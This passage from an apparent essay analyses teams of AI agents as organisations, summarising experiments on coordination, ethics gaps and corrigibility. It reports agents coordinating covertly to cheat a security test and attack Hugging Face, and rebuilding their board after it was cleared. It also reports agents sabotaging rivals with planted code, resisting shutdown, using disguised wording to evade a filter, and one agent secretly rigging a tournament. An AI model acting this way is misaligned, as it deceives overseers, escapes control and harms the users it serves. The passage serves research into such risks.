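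Patel thinks this would remove the principal-agent problem inside the firm, the difficulty of getting employees to serve their employer's interests instead of their own. The firm would look like a single intelligence from outside. He gives only a 25 percent chance that this picture is roughly right. He also expects the same problem to get worse between the firm and its shareholders, who would know as little about the firm as they do today. Firm A's owners would be in a similar position if their system negotiated faster than they could follow.

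*The Artificial Self* gives further reasons to expect good coordination. Instances can exchange text far faster than people can talk, and if one finds a method that works, the others can copy it at once. A coordinating system might also inspect its subordinates' internal activity for signs of bad intent, which a foreign minister cannot do with an ambassador.

The best evidence that a shared record can hold a large group together comes from the 1,000-agent team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Martin compares it with an earlier team of dozens of agents, which needed 11 days and a researcher's direction. That team's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and showed which were ready to work on.

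The larger team had neither the platform nor the researcher. It received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, 47 results from the earlier project, and general tools such as the shared database. Apart from the split between one lead and its helpers, nobody told it how to organize itself. The team used a third as many output tokens as its predecessor and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The database does not explain the whole difference, because the team also had a head start from the 47 results and ran on a newer model.

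Proving a theorem also suits a team of copies unusually well. All the agents had the same final goal, and they wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that could check every step. If two helpers disagreed about a proof, they could run it. Firm A's subagents have no such test for whether 60 units is a good offer, and their opponent may be trying to mislead them.

Sharing findings does not always make a group more efficient. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With one model, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter of the computing effort. About half of the 266 were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the core code that both searched, the two methods took about the same computing effort per flaw. The group did find different flaws, however,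 with only 12 in common, and its members built tools and learned to specialize.

Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether agents pool what they know. Groups of four discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, for example in hiring or investment. The facts known to every member favored the wrong option, while the facts favoring the right one were scattered among individual members. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups on the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

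These agents could talk to each other and had no reason to hide anything. Either they never mentioned the decisive facts or they didn't press them once the group seemed to agree, as often happens in human groups. The failure seems to shrink as models improve. Until it disappears, firm B cannot assume that a fact known to one of firm A's subagents will affect what the whole system does.

### Coordination that nobody ordered

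In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents began working together, although the company had meant each to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a very hard computer-security test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that one agent had created, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

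These agents built a shared record and divided the work, though no scaffold was meant to connect them and no human gave them a common plan. When the agent that had created the board was running out of computing budget, it handed its work to a successor with more resources. A project that continues when one instance replaces another has something in common with Shulman's superorganism. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI cleared the original board without detecting it and that the agents eventually set it up again. He also describes a case that seems less serious, in which instances of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs of a British government test.

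Most of the OpenAI agents never joined the group. If there were at least 20,000 in all, the 1,200 made up no more than 6 percent. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat on the test. Some of those that found it gave their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. The incident is therefore weak evidence that all copies of a model form one player, but better evidence that agents with similar aims can start to act as one when they read and write the same records.

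The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for these tests and was using models that refused fewer security-related requests. According to Anderson, the company believes that training agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents. If that is right, the group's unity came partly from a habit of accepting assignments, and so depended on some agent handing them out. The successor agent did this, and the group developed its own hierarchy and management rules, much as an organization would.

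## The case for treating an AI system as an organization

Allison's Model II explains a government's mistakes by its divided work and fixed routines, neither of which depends on its members being human. When an AI system splits a task among several instances, each one gets only part of the problem, and training gives them all habits that can act as fixed routines. The instances could therefore behave like a bureaucracy even if they shared every goal.

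*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Google, describes the underlying trade-off. A single agent keeps its whole history in one stream of memory. A team can explore several paths at once, but its members must compress what they know into messages, losing some of it. The paper calls this drawback a "coordination tax".

### How a team loses a condition

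Suppose firm A tells its orchestrator to win as many of the 100 units as it can without threatening firm B, a valued customer. The orchestrator asks the third subagent to draft the offer most likely to win a large share, but leaves out both the ban on threats and the reason for it. The subagent's draft hints at a lawsuit, because nothing in its context rules that out. A reviewing instance runs its usual checks on arithmetic and format and approves the draft, so the threat gets through even though all three instances were trying to serve firm A.

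Reports to the orchestrator can lose information too. Suppose the first subagent finds that firm A's chance in court is 0.8 if the judge admits a certain contract as evidence and 0.4 if not, and that the two rulings are equally likely. It reports only the average, 0.6. The judge then excludes the contract. The fourth subagent learns this from firm B, but its context contains only the 0.6, so it keeps demanding 60 units. Firm A's real minimum is now 30, and firm B will concede no more than 50. The demand leads to a lawsuit that a better-informed negotiator would have avoided.

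*AgentAsk* (2025) looked for errors like these in 824 logs from agent teams by classifying the messages between agents. It concluded that a fundamental cause of failure in such teams is one error spreading from message to message until the whole system fails.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled a broader catalogue of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams built with seven popular software frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure from a close study of 150 records and sorted them into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. They also found that teams often gained very little on popular benchmarks. The models they studied, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old, so the failures may have become rarer.

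Later work suggests that the catalogue is incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sampled 50 failures at random from its own collection, which includes problems developers met while building and maintaining such systems, and judged that 39 fit none of the 14 kinds. But it found a counterpart for all 14 in its own list, and it says the earlier catalogue draws finer distinctions about coordination. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that some of the 14, such as losing the conversation history, occur only when agents share a process, and disappear when each agent holds its own context. How a scaffold divides the work therefore affects which failures to expect.

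### Teams of consultants and programmers

These catalogues record how teams fail, but not whether a single instance would have done better. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with single instances directly. Most of its experiments used Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers designed 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer conflicted with the behaviour Anthropic trains Claude to show.

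In ten tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Each task was based on a case that a US federal agency had brought against a company or person. In one task, the client was a bank that wanted to earn more from lending. In the real case, Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims that it had discriminated against minority borrowers.

The other two tasks went to a team of programmers. One was to write a program that recommended news articles, using data in which false articles tended to attract more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

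In the consultancy, managers, specialists and "interns" emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. In the software team, a project manager divided the job among coding agents, who approved one another's work. To make the comparison fair to the single agent, Shen and colleagues gave it a list of the consultancy's roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them, and they allowed it more steps on the software tasks.

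Another AI model gave each proposal separate scores from 1 to 7 for business value and ethics. The ethics score measured how well the proposal followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how the model should behave. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the programs and counted outcomes such as false articles recommended or sepsis cases missed.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents using the same model. For the proposals, the ethics gap averaged 2.92 points. This was partly because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. In the scenario about expanding a social media business, single agents averaged 6.53 on ethics and teams averaged 3.41.

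The AI grader might have been rewarding cautious language, so crowdworkers, who were not specialists in ethics, also rated 74 proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI grader gave 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was smaller in the human ratings but still large. The crowdworkers' scores agreed only moderately with the grader's.

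The bank, for example, said in its request that its most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinanced and paid late fees. One agent working alone refused to target them and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business. One team recommended finding such borrowers by looking in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, and scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

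### Where the objections went

In the consultancy teams, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections or searching the web, did their work without considering ethics. Agents working alone saw the whole problem and always discussed ethics explicitly.

Colleagues often ignored emails that raised concerns, and then stopped writing to the agents who sent them. The communication director therefore got most of its material from agents willing to continue. In the bank's case, the concerns did reach the final proposal, but as advice to prepare documents justifying the plan to regulators.

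The software teams' reviewers did little better. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked the agent that ranked articles to approve it. The ranking agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work if it passed. The organizations Allison describes also apply their standard procedures to cases the procedures weren't designed for.

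Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, because each assumes that another agent is responsible for ethics. They infer this from reading transcripts and did not test it separately. They also note that models trained to be helpful tend to go along with requests from other agents, a habit that has little to do with missing information. When one agent proposed something unethical, others often added a warning to the proposal instead of rejecting it.

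Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, arranged in strict hierarchies, flat structures or random networks. The gap did not depend strongly on the structure, though hierarchies scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The agents' instructions had a clearer effect. In some versions, the researchers told some or all of the agents to ignore ethics, and even a few such agents lowered a team's ethics score without a proportionate gain in business value.

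### A newer model closes most of the gap

If dividing the work causes the problem, a better model might not solve it. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the difference in ethics scores between single agents and teams, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
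| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, the upgrade raised the ethics scores of both teams and single agents by about 0.21, leaving the gap unchanged, as would be expected if the newer model were more cautious in general. In the other two settings, the teams' scores rose much more than the single agents', and the teams' business advantage nearly vanished. The teams had become much more like single agents in both respects, but teams running on Opus 4.5 still occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores for an election campaign and a car plant.

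Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Teams running on GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails or format them correctly, so single agents frequently did better on business. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published rules, a gap appeared in only some scenarios.

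These results show that a model that behaves well alone will not necessarily behave well in a team of its copies. The problem may not be permanent, since one switch to a different model removed most of it in two of the three settings. Shen and colleagues built every task around a conflict between profit and ethics, so the results provide little evidence about how often such failures occur in ordinary work.

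### Facts that stay with one member

Anthropic's group decision experiment is a cleaner test of division, because the agents had no reason to disagree about goals. The decisive facts were scattered among four agents, a kind of problem psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were roughly 15 percentage points less accurate than a single agent that had all the facts, and groups on the other models were more than 60 points less accurate. Each model took part in 400 discussions, so chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

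Telling agents to take a lone dissenter more seriously might help them with hidden facts, but it could also make them easier to deceive. In another experiment, an agent used reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied, to make decisions such as which route to take. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy held at about 85 percent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. People manage this tradeoff partly through institutions such as courts, which discount the testimony of witnesses who have something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Anthropic notes that agents have no equivalent yet.

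Firm A could face both problems in one negotiation. Its first subagent may have the one fact that makes 60 units a bad offer, while firm B tries to plant false information.

### Territories in a shared program

Coordination is harder when team members depend on each other's work. To study this, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the code through pull requests, which the group could merge into the main version.

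Groups of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 proposals respectively, but completed few of them. Proposals often conflicted, and the agents abandoned those that did. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but they avoided conflicts mainly by working separately, and the typical agent shared few of its files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared code and still merged most of their changes.

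Agents with identical weights and the same goal divided a program into private territories in less than a day, much like Allison's "semi-feudal" organizations. They had no budgets to defend, so they probably did this because an agent that keeps to its own files gets its work accepted.

Appointing a leader made little difference. Some groups received only a general instruction to form teams and cooperate, some got a list of teams to form, and some had one agent designated as chief executive, which was to assign work to the others. All three setups produced bad games, with confusing controls and a pace that did not suit human players. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, so the results are weak evidence about leadership. But they fit Allison's doubts about how closely leaders can control an organization, since an agent named chief executive gets no extra room in its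 context to follow the work of 79 others.

### When dividing the work pays

The best example of agents successfully dividing work is Anthropic's search for security flaws. One group of agents found 266 flaws, and a group running on a different model, Opus 4.8, found 41. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were genuine and new. An agent that missed a flaw did not damage the other agents' work, so the group could tolerate mistakes that might have ruined the game.

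Kim and colleagues also found that whether a team outperforms a single agent depends on the task. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of models, team structures and tasks, giving teams and single agents similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, using a team under an orchestrator instead of a single agent raised the average success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, because different agents could study regulations, costs and markets at the same time. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, the same kind of team lowered the rate from 56.8 to 28.2 percent, and agents that had no contact until their results were combined reached only 17 percent.

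In the Minecraft runs, a single agent asked to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team given the same task assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work. The task had just three steps, but the team used much of its limited budget on messages about it.

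The study is also relevant to claims that a central coordinator makes teams safer. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator that could catch mistakes. The full paper explains that these figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed the task only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The orchestrator's advantage may be real, but it is much smaller than the first figures suggest.

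A negotiation includes both kinds of work. Firm A can safely divide a search through old contracts among many subagents. Exchanging offers is more like the Minecraft task because each step depends on the one before, so Model II's problems are more likely there.

### Agents that would each wait for approval

Dividing a system into many agents can also weaken human control. An AI agent is **corrigible** if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each member would be corrigible alone.

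In the starting model, one agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or forbid the action. The agent is unsure how valuable the action is. The human knows its value but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Waiting helps to prevent a harmful action, at the risk that the human will forbid a good one. Suppose the agent's belief about the value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent does best to wait if μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β), so a more uncertain agent defers to the human over a wider range of μ.

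In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm and want only what is best for the firm. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a variance of 1 in both cases. With β equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. If the other campaign were off, each agent would therefore wait for the marketing manager's approval, because 0.48 is just below the limit.

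If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm gets 40 percent of the first campaign's value plus 60 percent of the second's. Suppose the second agent launches its campaign without asking. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the two campaigns, adding the first one changes the firm's result by 0.4 × (*u*₁ − *u*₂). The first agent expects this change to be worth 0.4 × 0.96, or 0.384. But its variance is only 0.16 × 2, or 0.32, which reduces the limit to 0.16. The first agent is now too confident to wait, so it launches its own campaign in case the manager lets the other one run alone.

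The second agent has a similar reason to launch. Launching without approval is the only pair of fixed choices that neither agent would want to change on its own. Yet if both waited, the first agent's expected result would rise from −0.10 to 0.39, and the second's from 0.10 to 0.40. The problem disappears if the total value is just the sum of the two campaigns' values, because one agent's choice then has no effect on what the other's campaign contributes.

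An earlier version of the paper used the example of two nations' cyber-defence systems, each of which fears that the other will act first. The advertising example is more surprising, because Agrawal and colleagues give both agents the same payoff. The agents' problem is also easier to avoid in this example. They choose at the same time and cannot talk, and each keeps its opinion although it knows that the other disagrees. Copies of one model that could exchange their evidence might well come to agree and wait, although the hidden-profile experiment is a reason to doubt that they always would.

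### Where the comparison with a government fails

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, but that some of these failures can be more common among agents because they think differently from humans. The causes may also differ. Unlike Allison's Air Force officers, a subagent has no career to protect, and it usually stops existing when its task ends. It therefore lacks one motive for protecting a department, but also one motive for being careful, since a human analyst who buries a warning may have to answer for it years later.

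AI systems can also change much faster than the organizations Allison described. Firm A can rewrite its subagents' instructions in minutes and, as Anthropic points out, can copy or reassign an agent at will. Moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was like replacing the entire staff at once. Model II's rule of expecting tomorrow's behaviour to resemble today's is therefore less useful for AI systems, and what firm B learned about firm A's system in one negotiation may be out of date by the next. But fast changes help only if someone knows what to change, and new structures and a named chief executive did little for the teams in these experiments.

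Shared weights make copies easier to direct in some ways, since firm A doesn't have to reconcile the cultures of an army and a foreign ministry. But they also weaken review. Colonel Wright recognized the missile sites in Cuba because he asked a different question from other analysts. Copies, by contrast, show correlated behaviour, so a reviewer may miss what the author missed. Two approvals from the same model may then offer little more protection than one.

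Unlike a government, the designers of an AI system can also often choose whether to have an organization at all. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Many agents could instead share all their context, but Anthropic estimates that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it. If the records fit into one context and the talks leave enough time, firm A could avoid many of these problems by giving the whole negotiation to a single instance.

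## The case for treating instances as separate parties

The agents that wrote unethical proposals and the agents that divided a game into private territories all shared a goal with their teammates. The officials in Allison's Model III do not share a goal, and copies of an AI model may not either. Training gives every copy similar dispositions, such as a readiness to help whoever instructs it, but the instructions determine whom it helps and with what. According to Anthropic, only context, scaffold and model distinguish one agent from another. If two agents run on the same model, any lasting difference in their goals must therefore come from context or scaffold.

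Suppose firm A tells its fourth subagent to reach a settlement by Friday and its fifth to win as much as possible in court. Firm B offers 55 units. The fourth subagent would accept. The fifth would sue, because it expects a judgment of 60 units on average and nobody told it to subtract the 10 units that a case would cost. Firm A would be better off accepting, since suing would net only 50 units on average. The two subagents have identical weights and each is following its instructions correctly, but firm A cannot both settle and sue.

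Copies can end up with different goals because they receive different assignments, work for different people, or drift from their original goals during a long run.

### Three copies and one program

Anthropic tested the effect of different assignments in an experiment published in August 2026, after seeing something similar in real use. In each episode, three instances of one Claude model worked from separate virtual machines on a program that ran on a fourth. Each instance was told to rewrite the program's backend, the part that users do not see, in a different programming language (in some runs, Rust, Go and TypeScript). The instances did not know at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched the instances for four hours in each episode.

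Every model soon got into what Anthropic calls a turf war. The agents quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage their rivals' work while protecting their own. They locked each other out of accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs, disguised their own, and planted harmful code, some of it able to copy itself, that seemed to come from another agent.

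Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent won by taking away the others' access.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to take part any longer.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, by standing down or by some other means.
- **Not settled:** the conflict had not ended in any of these ways.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its episodes. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

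The 98 percent figure is based only on how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed its actions, and the three agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, although one agent had sole control partway through. It adds that Mythos models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can act forcefully sooner. In a dispute like firm A's, a temporary victory might leave enough time to file a lawsuit.

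The agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and meant no harm. Many left written apologies alongside the code, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that "my peers have behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had not.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language made the program perform best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be caught doing so. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program, which meant abandoning their users' instructions. The experiment came closest to Model III here, because the agents were bargaining over a procedure that each hoped would favour its own side. Their users might not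 have liked the result, since nobody had authorized the agents to settle the matter among themselves.

Anthropic designed the task so that the three assignments could not all succeed, and at least some of the agents had enough control over the shared machine to shut out the rest. The experiment therefore shows what copies may do when their orders clash completely and nobody is in charge, but it gives little evidence of how often such clashes occur.

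### A fight over shared files

Something similar happened by accident inside Anthropic. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, describes agents assigned to solve mathematics problems. A fault in the scaffold sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they had to share files, tools and a limit on how often they could call outside services. Many of the agents shut down others that were using the same resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some disguised their programs or launched decoys.

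Some agents also mistakenly thought an automatic filter was stopping them because of words in their reasoning, so they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". To that extent, they were trying to evade an imaginary filter rather than fighting one another.

Nobody had given these agents incompatible targets. Identical instructions can still put copies in conflict, because an instruction to "finish your task" gives each copy a different task to protect. Shared weights do not prevent this and may make it worse, since every copy is likely to think of the same way to clear a crowded folder.

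Anthropic considers such fights very rare. It monitors most internal use of its models and found only this one fight, though it involved many agents.

### One agent for each person

Agents that work for different people have more reason to compete, since those people may want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users had no built-in common goal, but they all needed some of the same scarce resource. The 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for adding code to a software release, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The researchers tested up to five models in each setting.

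| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

The agents in these teams could send each other messages. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result. The clinic's figures are the percentage of urgent cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who was moved to make room got a new one. In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did.

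The computing budget caused the most trouble. In one scenario, four researchers wanted work that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million, so somebody had to decide which jobs could wait. In larger teams, most agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent.

Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and on Qwen3.8-max stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually produced more value for the group than other episodes of the same scenario, though the researchers whose jobs were stopped would still have had cause to complain. The interference looks like the clearest sign of rivalry in the study, but an agent that cancels a colleague's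 unimportant job may be grabbing resources for its own user or doing what a sensible manager would do, since its user's interests and the group's can coincide.

In the group orders, at least one agent also overrode the user's special request in 65 to 77 percent of team episodes, depending on the model, for example by removing the item the user wanted. In more than half of the Claude teams' episodes, an agent made a claim about a person without evidence. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that either behaviour caused the poor results. They also used Opus 5, one of the tested models, to identify the unsupported claims and did not check its judgments against human judgments.

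In many cases, the agent that placed the order had not read its messages before it paid. The special request reached that agent in 94 to 99 percent of episodes, but was in its context when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent.

Different remedies worked in different settings. Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own helped the Claude teams share the computing budget at every team size. When the leader was instructed to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than a coordinator. For the software release, Opus 5 agents needed only to know the order of priority, and did about as well without a leader as with one. For group orders, allowing only a leader to check out worked no better than rerunning the failed episodes unchanged. With a software check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1 percent of the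 episodes they had previously failed, compared with 45.5 percent when the researchers simply reran them.

The clinic is the best evidence that agents with separate users do not always act as opposing parties. Each caller had an agent, but the Claude agents were too reluctant to move anyone's appointment, rather than too quick to fight over appointments. Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients for a later day, and Sonnet 5 agents offered them a place on a waiting list or self-care advice. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5, well above the rates for coordinators that had not received these instructions. The agents still worked for the same patients, so divided loyalties were probably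 not the main problem.

More communication did not reliably help either. Opus 5 teams in the clinic had a success rate of 81.0 percent without direct messages and 69.5 percent with them, although teams without direct messages could still read shared notes about each patient.

Much of the teams' shortfall therefore fits Model II better than Model III, because an agent that overlooks a message or waits for someone else to set priorities is not fighting for its user. Still, the study gives a company reason to think before giving each department its own agent, as some of Anthropic's customers had done. If firm A's sales and legal departments each have an agent with a say in the talks with firm B, firm A may do worse even if neither agent is trying to beat the other.

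### Goals that change along the way

Two copies could also start with the same instructions and come to pursue different goals. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of goal drift, defines it as an agent's tendency to move away from its normal behaviour when its environment contains competing goals, or after it has pursued another goal as a means to an end. The study followed agents through more than 100,000 tokens of context. All drifted further when the task required them to adapt over a long period and the environment pushed them towards another goal. One likely cause, for which the study found evidence, is that agents increasingly continue the patterns in their context as it grows longer.

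Newer models are better at resisting pressure to abandon their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximize profits for a hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and recent models mostly kept to that goal even when the researchers pushed them to abandon it. But when a recent model took over a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, it often drifted too instead of correcting course. A model's ability to rank conflicting instructions was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift.

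This matters in a negotiation that lasts months. Firm A might expect to restore the original goal by replacing a subagent that had become too hostile to firm B. But if the replacement starts by reading its predecessor's notes, it may become hostile too. A new official who inherits a department's files also inherits some of its opinions, but usually has other experience to judge them by.

Neither study measured whether two copies drift apart. If the same pressures act on both, they may drift in the same direction and still share a goal, though the wrong one. They are more likely to diverge when their work gives them very different records, for example if one subagent spends weeks reading about firm B's broken promises while another exchanges friendly messages with the firm's staff.

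### Whether a word from a human would end it

If someone had told all three agents in Anthropic's turf wars to use Rust, they would probably have had no reason left to fight. In this they differ from people with different values, who may keep disagreeing even after clearing up every misunderstanding. The agents that called a truce said the problem was conflicting orders and asked for the kind of human decision that would resolve it. Anthropic does not report any runs in which a human made that decision, so we can only infer that it would have worked.

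The instructions do not fully explain the agents' behavior, since nobody told them to lock out their rivals or plant code in another agent's name. Their willingness to do so must have come largely from the model, because different models behaved very differently under the same instructions. The three agents in each episode ran on the same model, so although their different assignments brought them into conflict, they shared the values that led them to use these tactics.

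When agents serve different people, it may be harder to get a human to settle conflicts between the agents. If four researchers together want nearly three times the available budget, clarification from any one of them will not help, because only someone with authority over all four can settle the matter. Firm A's chief executive has that authority over the firm's departments, but no one has it over both firm A and firm B unless they go to court.

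Agents sometimes take a conflict to the right human without help. *Trilemma* (2026) describes simulated workplaces in which the agents of two data scientists, Alice and Carol, each try to keep their user off a task without revealing that she wants to avoid a colleague, Bob. The researchers searched 88 runs with GLM-5.3-flash and discuss four in detail. In two, each agent told the other that it had a reason unrelated to the work, and they agreed to take the problem together to a human, Mary. In the other two, the agents never acted on the possibility that both users had the same motive, and in one of those they argued only over who had claimed which task. Four runs are far too few to establish a pattern, but they fit Anthropic's view that a conflict is easier to end when agents consider the other side's motives.

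### Stakes that come with the job

Allison's line "where you stand depends on where you sit" may describe instances better than it describes officials. McNamara's caution early in the missile crisis did not come from his post, but a fresh instance has little to shape its position except its assignment and a character it shares with every other copy. If firm B learned that one of firm A's subagents had been told to win in court, it could predict that subagent's position more confidently than Khrushchev could have predicted McNamara's.

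An instance also has much less at stake in its assignment, because it has no career or department to protect. The two Mythos 5 agents that lost the tournament gave up their assignments gracefully. The Air Force would be unlikely to give up its bombers if a missile scored better on a test partly designed by the Navy.

Officials also hesitate to sabotage colleagues they will have to keep working with, and they have meetings and an agreed way to make decisions. The agents in the turf wars began with none of this, and they first learned of each other from the trouble they were causing. A fairer comparison would be two ministries that did not know of each other until their troops met. The experiment cannot show how three copies would behave if they had a superior to consult from the start.

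### What a lasting faction would look like

A government faction outlasts any single dispute. Its members support each other on new questions, recruit successors and may resist a decision after the leader has made it. Copies of a model that disagree about a programming language for one afternoon have not shown any of these behaviors.

A simple extension of Anthropic's experiment could test whether a division between agents outlasts the conflicting goals that caused it. After the three agents had fought for a while, the experimenters would give them all the same target language, leave their notes in place, and see whether they still obstructed one another. The experimenters could then repeat the test with new instances that had no notes. Copies with the same weights, the same instructions and empty contexts have almost no way to know which side they are on, so any faction that survived among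 them would depend on some other signal, such as a mark in the files they were working on. The evidence would be stronger if agents recognized old allies during an unrelated task, or kept working against their former rivals after a human had plainly told them to stop.

Nobody appears to have found a faction of this kind. Anthropic used other models to review several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos 5's training and saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals. That is evidence against a hidden goal shared by every copy, but a review of separate transcripts could easily miss an alliance whose signs are spread thinly across many of them. Anthropic also reviewed a set of security incidents involving its models and found that each came from a single instance, which kept to its assigned exercise and did not try to coordinate with other agents.

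When Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos Preview to check the company's assessment of Mythos 5, the instance wrote about "my alignment properties" as if it were the model under review. This one slip suggests that instances do not draw firm lines even between models, though Anthropic treats it as a mistake and it may have been just careless wording.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to forming a lasting group. They rebuilt their message board after OpenAI cleared it, and one agent passed its work to a successor. But they were copies joining together against the rules of a test, and they had no rival group. Anderson notes that there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. He adds that its aim stayed modest, since the agents were only trying to get the answers to their security test.

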